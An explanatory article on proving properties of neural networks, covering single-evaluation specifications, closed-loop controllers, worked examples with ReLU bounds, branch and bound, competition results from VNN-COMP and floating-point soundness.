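# Verifying neural networks that act over time, and learning what to verify

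## What is proved when a neural network is verified, and why faster proofs are not enough

Neural network verification proves mathematically how a trained neural network behaves. A test checks the network's answer to one input, while a proof covers every input in a stated set, including the infinitely many that will never be tested. The field grew out of formal methods, the discipline of proving that circuits and programs meet their requirements. Most of its results concern a single run of a network, from one input to one answer, and show that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly.

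Many of the networks that people most want to trust steer or brake many times a minute, and each decision changes the situation the network faces next. A useful proof about such a network has to cover its behaviour over time, and somebody has to work out what that behaviour should be.

### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the distance and speed of a nearby car, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function to those sums, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Verification usually starts after training, when the weights are fixed, so the proof is about one specific function *f*.

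A specification is a precise statement of required behaviour. For one evaluation of a network *f*, it consists of a precondition, which is a set *X* of inputs, and a postcondition, which is a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. The network meets the specification if *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. It returns "verified", "violated" or "unknown", and a good "violated" answer comes with a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, which gives each tool a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. The specification file describes what a counterexample would look like, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

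A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute an over-approximation of the outputs, meaning a set that contains every output the network can produce on *X* and perhaps some that it cannot. If this larger set fits inside *Y*, the real outputs do too. If part of it lies outside *Y*, the verifier has to answer "unknown", because that part may contain no real outputs. The field considers a wrong answer much worse than an inconclusive one. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

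A proof is also sound only relative to the arithmetic it assumes. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while a running network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues concede that the numerical details of a run can change whether an input very close to the boundary is a counterexample.

### From one decision to a closed loop

A policy is a network that chooses actions based on what it observes. Engineers call it a controller when it steers a physical system. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the network receives a numerical reward for its actions.

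To reason about what happens after the action, one needs an environment model, a mathematical description of how the world responds. For a car this might be its equations of motion together with limits on wind and road friction. Policy and environment model together form a closed loop. If *s*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t* and *g* is the environment model, then *s*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*s*ₜ, *f*(*s*ₜ)), and the result goes back in at the next step. (A policy that sees the world through a camera receives an image of *s*ₜ instead of *s*ₜ itself, which adds another thing to model.)

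People say "the network is verified" of at least four different claims.

| Claim | What it states | What it needs besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | Every input in *X* gives an output in *Y* | A precondition and a postcondition |
| Fixed horizon | From every starting state in a given set, the loop stays safe for *T* steps | An environment model and a value of *T* |
| Unlimited time | From every starting state in a given set, the loop stays safe at every later step | An environment model and an argument that covers all later steps at once |
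| Probability | The chance of a violation is at most *p* | A probability distribution over inputs, starting states or disturbances |

The first kind dominates in practice. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call one-step analysis the most mature class of tools for policies. They also point out that a policy that is robust at every single step can still fail because small errors compound.

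Verification over a fixed time horizon can account for the environment, but its guarantee covers only that period. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives adaptive cruise control as an example where this is clearly inadequate, because whether the car hits the one in front should not depend on how long the trip lasts. Separately, verification can address probabilities, such as the chance of a bad action at one step or of a crash during a whole drive. When such a probability is estimated by sampling, the confidence that the estimate is right also matters.

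### One proof, two vehicles

Suppose a network steers a vehicle, treated as a point, along a lane that extends 1 m to either side of its centre line. At each step the steering is off by some error *e*, and a sound verifier has proved that *e* never exceeds 0.05 m in either direction. We also assume that the precondition covers every observation the vehicle can meet. This is a generous assumption, because the bound isn't guaranteed for observations outside the precondition. The vehicle starts at the centre, and *x*ₜ is its distance from the centre after *t* steps.

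In the first vehicle, errors add up, so *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ. In the worst case, every error points the same way and the offset after *t* steps is 0.05*t* metres. A network that makes the vehicle drift 5 cm to the left at every step therefore satisfies the one-step theorem, but the vehicle reaches the edge of the lane after 20 steps, at 1.00 m, and leaves it on step 21, at 1.05 m.

In the second vehicle, the loop also shrinks the existing offset by 10% a step, perhaps because a conventional mechanism pulls the vehicle back towards the middle: *x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*x*ₜ + *e*ₜ. Now the worst case is a geometric sum:

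0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵗ⁻¹) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This stays below 0.5 m for every *t*. There is a shorter way to prove this. If the offset is at most 0.5 m now, then after one more step it is at most 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 m. The offset starts within this bound and every step preserves it, so the bound always holds.

The network and the theorem about it are the same in both cases. The factor 0.9 decides the matter, and it appears nowhere in the one-step proof. Both vehicles satisfy the claim about one evaluation, and both are safe over a horizon of 20 steps. Only the second has a guarantee for unlimited time. (The bound does not prove that the first vehicle will crash, either. A network whose errors alternate left and right would keep it near the centre.)

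A claim about probability can look different. Suppose the first vehicle's errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 m and 0.05 m. To leave the lane within 21 steps, it would need almost every error to be close to the maximum and in the same direction, which has a chance of about 2 in 10²⁶. This low probability does not make the vehicle safe over longer runs, because the typical spread of the offset grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches a metre by step 1,200. The probability also holds only if the errors are independent, which they are not for the network that always drifts left.

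One can repair the claim about the first vehicle by working backwards from the loop. The vehicle stays in the lane only if the error at offset *x* lies between −1 − *x* and 1 − *x*. This allows an error of up to a metre either way at the centre but none to the left at the left edge, so the requirement on a single decision has to depend on the vehicle's position. For the second vehicle, an error of up to 0.1 m is safe anywhere in the lane, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.

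Teuber and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. They start from an abstract control strategy that control theorists have already proved safe, such as a set of rules saying when a car may brake, coast or accelerate. From that proof they derive a formula that each decision of the network must satisfy, and they check the formula with one-evaluation verification. If the check succeeds, the system is safe for unlimited time. This is the best example of how one-evaluation tools can help verify a system that acts over time. However, the method requires a suitable existing safety proof. The derived formulas also often contain polynomials, which the standard tools do not accept, so they built a second method to break the formulas into simpler queries.

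The problem in the lane example also occurs in aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn, and researchers have long tested verifiers on a set of neural networks made from an early prototype of it. Most researchers checked one-step properties, such as that the networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every command instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They still found near mid-air collisions. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

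### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

So far we have assumed that the vehicle should stay near the centre of its lane. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, that assumption is wrong, and a flawless verifier would still certify a vehicle that drives into the lorry.

This second gap is easiest to see in local robustness, the requirement the field uses most. Given an input *x* and a radius ε, local robustness requires that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance ε of *x*. For images, "distance" often means the largest change to any single pixel. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that the field settled on robustness because writing down what a network should do is often impractical or impossible when inputs are images or text. Nobody can list the arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian, for example, but robustness needs only an example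 input, a distance and a radius. When inputs are physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu, engineers write more meaningful properties.

The formula compares the network's outputs only with each other, so a network that answers "stop sign" to every image is locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Researchers usually guard against this by starting from a correctly labelled image and requiring that label throughout the region. This doesn't establish whether the label is correct for every image in the region.

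*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier's makers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, it would give the correct label after any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images automatically and 50 by hand, all within that limit, and asked people what digits they saw. On the automatic set, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time, much as the proof would suggest, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of the images. On the hand-made set it agreed with them on 12%, because most of those images now showed a different digit. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label even when an alteration within the limit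 had changed the digit.

These are small samples of a very simple kind of image, and 0.4 is a large radius. The automatic method changed people's minds about 21% of the images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 37% at 0.4, so a smaller radius helps. But every image has some smallest change that makes people see a different digit. If the radius is larger than that change, the network can pass verification only by giving wrong answers. If it is smaller, the proof leaves out many larger changes that are harmless, such as moving the whole digit slightly to one side. Tramèr and colleagues show that designing a distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so trying one mathematical distance after another is unlikely to solve the problem.

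VNN-LIB, the standard format in which most tools read specifications, used to reinforce the habit. Alberti and colleagues complained that it allowed only linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, accepts nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification, and Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the competition's main track was available in it. One obstacle to writing better requirements is therefore going away, but deciding what to require is as hard as before.

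### How researchers stated the two needs

Both problems were in view early. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, revised a paper that they had first published in July 2016. They start from the three things that formal verification needs as input: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. For systems that learn, they argue, all three are hard to supply. They list five challenges:

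- Modelling the environment. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to name all the relevant variables, and a model loose enough to allow for everything produces too many false alarms to be useful.
- Writing the specification. They ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and have no ready answer.
- Modelling a system that learns, which may have a vast number of parameters and may go on changing as new data arrive.
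- Building computational engines for training, testing and verification, including engines that can handle quantities and probabilities as well as yes-or-no questions.
- Designing systems that are correct by construction, so that less is left to prove afterwards.

Only the fourth is mainly about proof methods. For specifications, they recommend describing the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving, instead of defining what a pedestrian looks like. They think this is usually easier, and it probably is, though somebody still has to choose the distance. For the learned component inside the vehicle, they suggest inferring a "likely specification" from observed behaviour, a technique known as specification mining. Their agenda therefore includes both extensions, with a requirement on the closed loop and a partly learned requirement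 on the network within it.

Three years later, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind made similar requests from the machine-learning side. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019) defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and goes through ways to test for bugs, train them away and prove their absence. It closes with four directions for future work: using learning to help with evaluation and verification, building public tools, looking beyond small changes to images, and learning specifications. Correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, they write, so future systems would have to use "partial human specifications and learn further specifications from evaluative feedback". That is, people would state what they can and then judge examples of behaviour, and a program would infer the rest.

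Kohli and colleagues call for going beyond single predictions earlier in the same post, where they discuss testing. Most work on rare failures had dealt with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, and largely with image classification. They wanted to extend it to other settings and described their own work on reinforcement-learning agents. In a 3D navigation task, agents that matched human performance on average failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes, which random testing almost never found. Their work looked for failures and left open how to prove that none remain.

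Progress since then has been uneven. Marzari and colleagues report that verification over many steps still lacks standard benchmarks in 2026, which makes it hard to tell which methods perform best.

### Why cheaper proofs are still necessary

The yearly effort to make verifiers faster still matters, because both extensions need more and larger proofs.

One way to verify a loop over 20 steps is to unroll it, so that the verifier must analyze 20 copies of the network with the environment model between them. Another, which Bak and Tran used, is to divide the space of possible situations into small cells and deal with each separately. Their first, coarse division of the dangerous situations had 1,267,200 cells. When they restricted the aircraft to a narrow range of high speeds, they obtained a proof of safety, which took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.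 They kept the computation this small by rounding the inputs to a finite grid and running the networks on every grid point, so the proof holds for the rounded system and not for the original.

A typical VNN-COMP benchmark might allow 3.6 minutes for each of 100 queries. If each of the 1,267,200 cells needed only one query, and every query used its full 3.6 minutes, one machine would take more than eight years to run them all.

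Learning the requirement also multiplies the work, because each candidate requirement needs its own proof. When a proof fails, either the network or the candidate may be wrong, and after correcting either one, the verifier has to start again. Even without learning, designers want results for all the relevant inputs, but a standard robustness query covers only the neighbourhood of one. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this is difficult because complete verifiers can take exponential time and incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks.

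In their survey, Marzari and colleagues call scalability "the dominant bottleneck" for verification over many steps, and a few pages later they describe the whole subject as "not merely a scaling problem but a conceptual one". The lane example supports both views. Proving the 0.05 m bound in a millisecond would not make the first vehicle any safer on step 21. But a requirement that does keep it in the lane has to be checked at every position across the road and again after each revision. That takes a great many proofs, and how many are practical depends on how much computation each one needs.

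## Proving a property of one network evaluation, and what it costs

Most of the computation in a proof goes to handling the ReLUs. Without them, a network's output would be a weighted sum of its inputs, and finding its largest value over a box of inputs would take one line of arithmetic. But each ReLU can be in either an inactive phase, where it outputs zero, or an active phase, where it passes its input through. A verifier has to account for every combination of phases that some input in the precondition can produce.

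A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers go about this:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* between 0 and 2

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. A verifier has to work out this range from the weights.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation computes a lower and an upper bound on the result of each operation. Since *x* lies in [0, 2], so does ReLU(*x*). Since *x* − 1 lies in [−1, 1], the second ReLU lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second ReLU from the first gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0, so *f* lies in [−1, 2].

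This interval is sound but too wide. An output of −1 would need the first ReLU to be 0, which happens only at *x* = 0, and the second to be 1, which happens only at *x* = 2. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, even though both receive the same *x*. In a deep network, this loss of precision recurs at every layer. However, the bounds take only about as much computation as running the network twice.

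### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to *x* by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. CROWN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, first checks which neurons need this relaxation. The first ReLU in the example never receives a negative input, so its output is *x* and the neuron is called stable. The second is unstable because it can receive both negative and positive inputs.

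For an unstable neuron with input *z* between *l* and *u*, the upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here it is (*z* + 1)/2, which equals *x*/2. The lower line is α*z*, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid. The second ReLU enters *f* with a minus sign, so a lower bound on *f* needs its upper line, and an upper bound on *f* needs its lower line:

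*f*(*x*) ≥ *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2 ≥ 0

*f*(*x*) ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 1) = (1 − α)*x* + α ≤ 2 − α

The result is [0, 2] with α = 0 and [0, 1], the true range, with α = 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound whenever the optimisation stops.

Good slopes are not always enough. Slide the same function half a unit to the right:

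*h*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) − ReLU(*x* − 1.5)

The true range of *h* on [0, 2] is still [0, 1], but both neurons are now unstable. Even the best slopes give bounds of [−0.125, 1.125], so this relaxation cannot prove that *h* stays below 1.1.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits such a problem into easier cases. Splitting the input range of *h* at *x* = 0.5 gives two such cases. Below 0.5, both neurons are inactive and *h* is 0. Above 0.5, the first neuron is active, only the second is unstable, and linear relaxation bounds *h* by exactly [0, 1].

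For the original *f*, the natural place to split is *x* = 1. The table shows which of three true properties each method can prove.

| Method | Bounds on *f* | *f* ≤ 2.5 | *f* ≥ −0.5 | *f* ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] | verified | unknown | unknown |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | [0, 2] | verified | verified | unknown |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | [0, 1] | verified | verified | verified |
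| Intervals, split at *x* = 1 | [0, 2] | verified | verified | unknown |
| Linear relaxation, split at *x* = 1 | [0, 1] | verified | verified | verified |

After the split, every ReLU is a straight line on each side, so linear relaxation is exact and the slope no longer matters. Interval bounds improve much less. On [1, 2] they still don't account for the two neurons rising together, and on a piece of width *w* their upper bound is 1 + *w*. Proving *f* ≤ 1.1 this way takes ten pieces on [1, 2] alone, and no finite number of pieces is enough to prove *f* ≤ 1. If a network has five inputs and each needs ten pieces, the total is 100,000, so a tighter bound can be worth the extra computation.

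In larger networks the verifier can split either the range of an input or the phase of a neuron. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting on phases as a tree. The root is the original question, and each branch fixes one more neuron as active or inactive. At each node the verifier recomputes its bounds. It discards everything below the node if the bounds rule out a violation, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits again. Once every phase is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can settle the case exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

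Splitting inputs works best when the network has few of them. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

### Why the worst case is so hard

A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, so each network has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Bounds usually rule out nearly all of these, but probably no method can avoid exponential work on every network, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete.

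The reason is that such networks can encode logic puzzles. In the problem 3-SAT, one gets a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C" and has to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. A benchmark in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, turns random 3-SAT puzzles into verification problems. One way to build the network is this:

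- Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true.
- For each clause, let *s* be the number of its conditions that hold, here *a* + (1 − *b*) + *c*. One neuron computes ReLU(1 − *s*), which is 1 if none hold and 0 if at least one does.
- Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of those neurons. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
- For each variable, compute ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5). This is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up, so requiring it to be at most zero excludes half-true answers.

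An input that makes the first output reach 1 while the second stays at zero exists exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does. The phases of the neurons at a violating input are a short proof that such an input exists, because a linear program can check them quickly. These two facts make the problem NP-complete.

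That describes only the worst case. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 of these problems with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

### What current verifiers can settle

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each of which needed votes from at least half of the participants, and the extended track had 9. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular-track problems, or 95%.

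That percentage flatters the field a little. Some 40% of the problems come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, all of which α,β-CROWN solved. Results for single benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
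| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Every problem for the largest network in the table was solved, partly because some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but α,β-CROWN left over a third of their problems unsolved. They contain operations, such as softmax, that are not piecewise linear, and their benchmark allows every pixel to change.

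The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a plain CROWN-style pass could verify. So 64.5% is a share of the harder cases, and the share for all images would be higher. However, a solved image problem usually covers only tiny changes to one picture, such as a brightness change of 1/255 per pixel in the transformer benchmark.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same method, branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor. The results of the 2026 competition, held in July, support this observation. α,β-CROWN won again, and seven of the nine benchmarks from the previous extended track moved into the regular track, which grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. Second place went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude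 Code.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool in the 2026 field, searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these works. It never splits a problem. Ladner and colleagues report that it came ninth of 13, ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier that had come sixth the year before. Scores are summed over benchmarks and nnenum entered only half of the regular ones, so the ranking doesn't show that SuperSimple is the stronger method. The result suggests that an engineer without specialist knowledge can prove some properties with bounds alone.

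### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can behave identically and still differ in how hard they are to verify. On [0, 2] the function *f* equals

1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

This version has one neuron. Its input lies in [−1, 1] and its output in [0, 1], so *f* lies in [0, 1]. The method that needs the least computation now gives the exact answer without splitting.

Several training methods make networks easier to verify. Interval-bound training draws a small box around each training example, computes interval bounds on the output, and penalises the worst output those bounds allow. Other methods favour stable neurons, which need no relaxation and no split. These methods usually reduce accuracy, since a network that must give tight bounds everywhere has less freedom to fit its data. They can also help when the network is a controller, because a network whose output changes little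 with its input adds less uncertainty at each step of a closed loop.

ReluSplitter, a competition benchmark, shows how much stability matters by rewriting the networks in existing problems so that they compute the same functions with more unstable neurons. The 2025 set had 220 problems drawn from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, each with three times its original time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of them, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24, although nnenum had solved every problem in the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark. The comparison is loose because problems from the other three benchmarks may already have been hard. Still, the rewriting doesn't change what a network computes, so any added difficulty comes from how the weights represent the function.

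For the same reason, certified robustness (the share of test inputs at which a verifier can prove a network robust) can vary with the training seed. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If one seed produced the two-neuron version of *f* and another produced the one-neuron version, every test on [0, 2] would give the same results for both, but an interval verifier would certify "at most 1" for only one of them.

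This makes it risky to judge a training method by a single network. The CORA benchmark compares ordinary training, interval-bound training and a third method on three sets of images, with one network for each combination. If one method looked better, the seed could be the reason. Researchers who compare methods should train several networks with each and report the spread. But a company that wants to deploy one network can train ten, verify them all and ship the best. The proof for that network is as good as any other, though the company can't present the result as typical of the method.

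### Reusing work between queries

People usually run a verifier more than once on the same network. To find the largest change an image classifier tolerates, for example, they test one radius, then larger or smaller ones, until they have narrowed down the limit. Most verifiers start from scratch on each run.

Elsaleh and colleagues instead record conflicts, their term for combinations of neuron phases that the verifier has found to be impossible. A later search can drop any branch that reaches a recorded combination. This is sound only if the new query refines the old one, meaning that the old query's input set contains all the new inputs and its set of violating outputs contains all the new violating outputs. In the example *f*, the second neuron can never be active on [0, 0.8]. A verifier that carried this conflict over to [0, 2] would ignore every input above 1. When the search for a radius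 moves up and down, a query can therefore reuse conflicts only from queries with larger radii.

They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and measured it on three tasks:

- For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, they searched for the largest safe radius. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and the number of images finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
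- For a spacecraft docking problem, they took 491 queries that needed input splitting. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. They left out another 189 queries that needed no splitting, where the method cannot help.
- For traffic signs, they looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to fix the network's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse, and for those the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

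A factor of two is welcome but does not change which networks are within reach. Most of the digit images remained unfinished either way.

Proofs can also be shared between different inputs. Suppose a verifier has shown that every set of values inside some box at the third layer leads to the answer "stop sign". If the third-layer bounds for another picture fit entirely inside that box, the verifier can finish that picture's proof without analyzing the remaining layers. This works only if both queries require the same answer and use the same later layers. Pictures that look alike to a person may still produce bounds that only partly overlap, and then the verifier has wasted the time it spent checking whether they fit.

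Reusing splits is safer because it needs no containment condition. Any split is valid as long as the verifier checks both halves. Elsaleh and colleagues mention earlier tools that verify a network and, after someone modifies it, start the new search with the splits that worked before.

### Choosing where to split

The choice of split can affect how long a search takes. One split at *x* = 0.5 or *x* = 1 is enough to prove that the shifted function *h* stays below 1.1. A split at *x* = 0.1 leaves an upper bound of about 1.105 on the right-hand part, so the verifier has to split again. When there are thousands of neurons to choose from, a series of poor splits can use up the whole time limit.

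Most tools choose which neuron to split by a hand-written rule, for instance by estimating which neuron contributes most to the looseness of the bound. A learned rule instead uses a model trained on earlier searches to predict which split will tighten the bound most. Training can take a lot of computation, because the best examples come from trying many splits at each node and recording which one helped. The model doesn't need to be verified, because a bad prediction only slows the search. The gain depends on how closely new problems resemble the training problems.

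Using each split well can matter as much as choosing which split to make. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added a step that uses the bounds at each node to remove parts of the problem already shown to be safe. The team reports that this cut the number of subproblems and the running time by over half on one group of control problems.

### Finding every violating input

A counterexample shows that a network can fail but not how widely. Engineers may want to find all the situations where a policy chooses a bad action, so that they can collect more training data there or hand control to a backup system.

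Suppose the output of *f* should not exceed 0.9, so every input above 0.9 violates the property. After a split at *x* = 1, the verifier can determine that *f* is 1 throughout [1, 2] and report that whole interval as violating. This partial answer is sound because it contains no safe inputs, and it covers 1 of the 1.1 units that violate, or 91%. The rest lies in the left half, which contains both safe and violating inputs, so the verifier has to keep splitting there to locate the boundary at 0.9.

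In many dimensions that boundary may consist of an enormous number of small flat faces, and describing it takes most of the time. Marzari and colleagues note that the exact problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle instead of finding one. They give these figures for VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend:

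| Method | Violating region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP, sound partial answer | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe, probabilistic | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe, probabilistic | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

Finding only 90% of the region instead of all of it makes the search about 500 times faster, and accepting a small chance of error makes it roughly 40 times faster again. The second speedup is less dependable. On a harder task, where one aircraft has to rejoin another in formation, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 79% of the region, while RF-ProVe found 90% in 66 seconds. On a simulated moon landing, RF-ProVe took 59 seconds and PREMAP took 85.

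Covering 90% of the violating inputs is probably enough for collecting training data. But a backup system that takes over only inside the reported region would miss the remaining tenth, so its designers need a set that contains every violating input, even if it also includes some safe ones.

### When the deployed network is not quite the one in the proof

Rounding can make a property proved in exact arithmetic fail on the deployed network. Suppose a neuron adds *x*, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is *x*, so a verifier can prove that the result is at least 0.6 for every *x* between 0.6 and 1.

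Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and cannot represent 16,777,217. If the computer adds the terms from left to right, *x* + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216, and the result is 0 for every input that the proof covers. If it adds the two large numbers first, the result is *x*, which is correct. The proof therefore holds only for the second program, although both implement the same network.

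Ordinary networks rarely contain numbers this extreme, though someone who supplies a network could plant them. More commonly, rounding causes an error in the sixth or seventh digit. Such an error matters only near the property's limit, but counterexamples are often that close because the search for them stops as soon as it crosses the limit. In 2025 the competition's organisers found, for the first time, counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another.

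They scored the results twice, once exactly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth, and the difference was large for some tools. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists entirely of problems with hidden counterexamples, so "verified" is always wrong there. NeuralSAT gave that answer 12 times and CORA 18 times. Under the exact rule those answers earned points, and under the tolerant rule they counted as errors. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first under the exact rule with 190 images "verified". The tolerant rule marked 19 of those as wrong and put it last. (One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so rounding may not be the whole explanation.)

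Neither rule is fully satisfactory. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the specification changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the loosened one. The 2026 rules therefore require the input of a counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to mark another tool's "verified" result as wrong.

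Engineers deploying a network have better options than a scoring rule. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its rounding never makes a bound too tight. PyRAT offers floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor. Even so, the proof may not cover a deployed program that adds its terms in another order. Engineers can specify the exact software and hardware that the proof covers, or prove the property with a margin larger than any rounding error the deployed program can make. In the three-term example, that margin would have to be as large as *x* itself.

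Bugs in the verifier are a separate problem, and proofs that another program can check would help catch them. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, which currently requires evidence only when a tool reports "violated".

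## Bounding a controlled system over a fixed time

The methods so far bound what a network outputs when it runs once. Reachability analysis bounds the states of the closed loop over time. It starts from the set of possible initial states and computes, for each later moment up to the horizon, a set that contains every state the system could be in at that moment.

Tools for this have their own annual contest, ARCH-COMP. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is an adaptive cruise controller, and it shows what an engineer has to fix before the analysis can start:

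- The starting set. The lead car is 90 to 110 m along the road, the controlled car is at 10 to 11 m, and their speeds are about 32 and 30 m/s.
- The environment model. Differential equations give the position, speed and acceleration of both cars, including air drag. The lead car suddenly slows down.
- The control period. The network chooses an acceleration every 0.1 s, and the car holds it until the next choice.
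- The unsafe set. The gap must not fall below 10 m plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 s.
- The horizon. The claim covers 5 s, or 50 decisions.

### Searching for a violation first

One unsafe run refutes the claim, so it makes sense to look for one before attempting a proof. The simplest way is to simulate runs from random starting states, but corners of the starting set are often a better guess. On a benchmark with a simple aircraft model, the tool JuliaReach started from the highest allowed value in every dimension and took 2 s to find a violation, which occurred within seven control periods. A search can also repeatedly adjust the starting state to bring the run closer to the unsafe set. Directed search matters most when failures are rare, as they were for the maze-navigating agents that Kohli and colleagues described.

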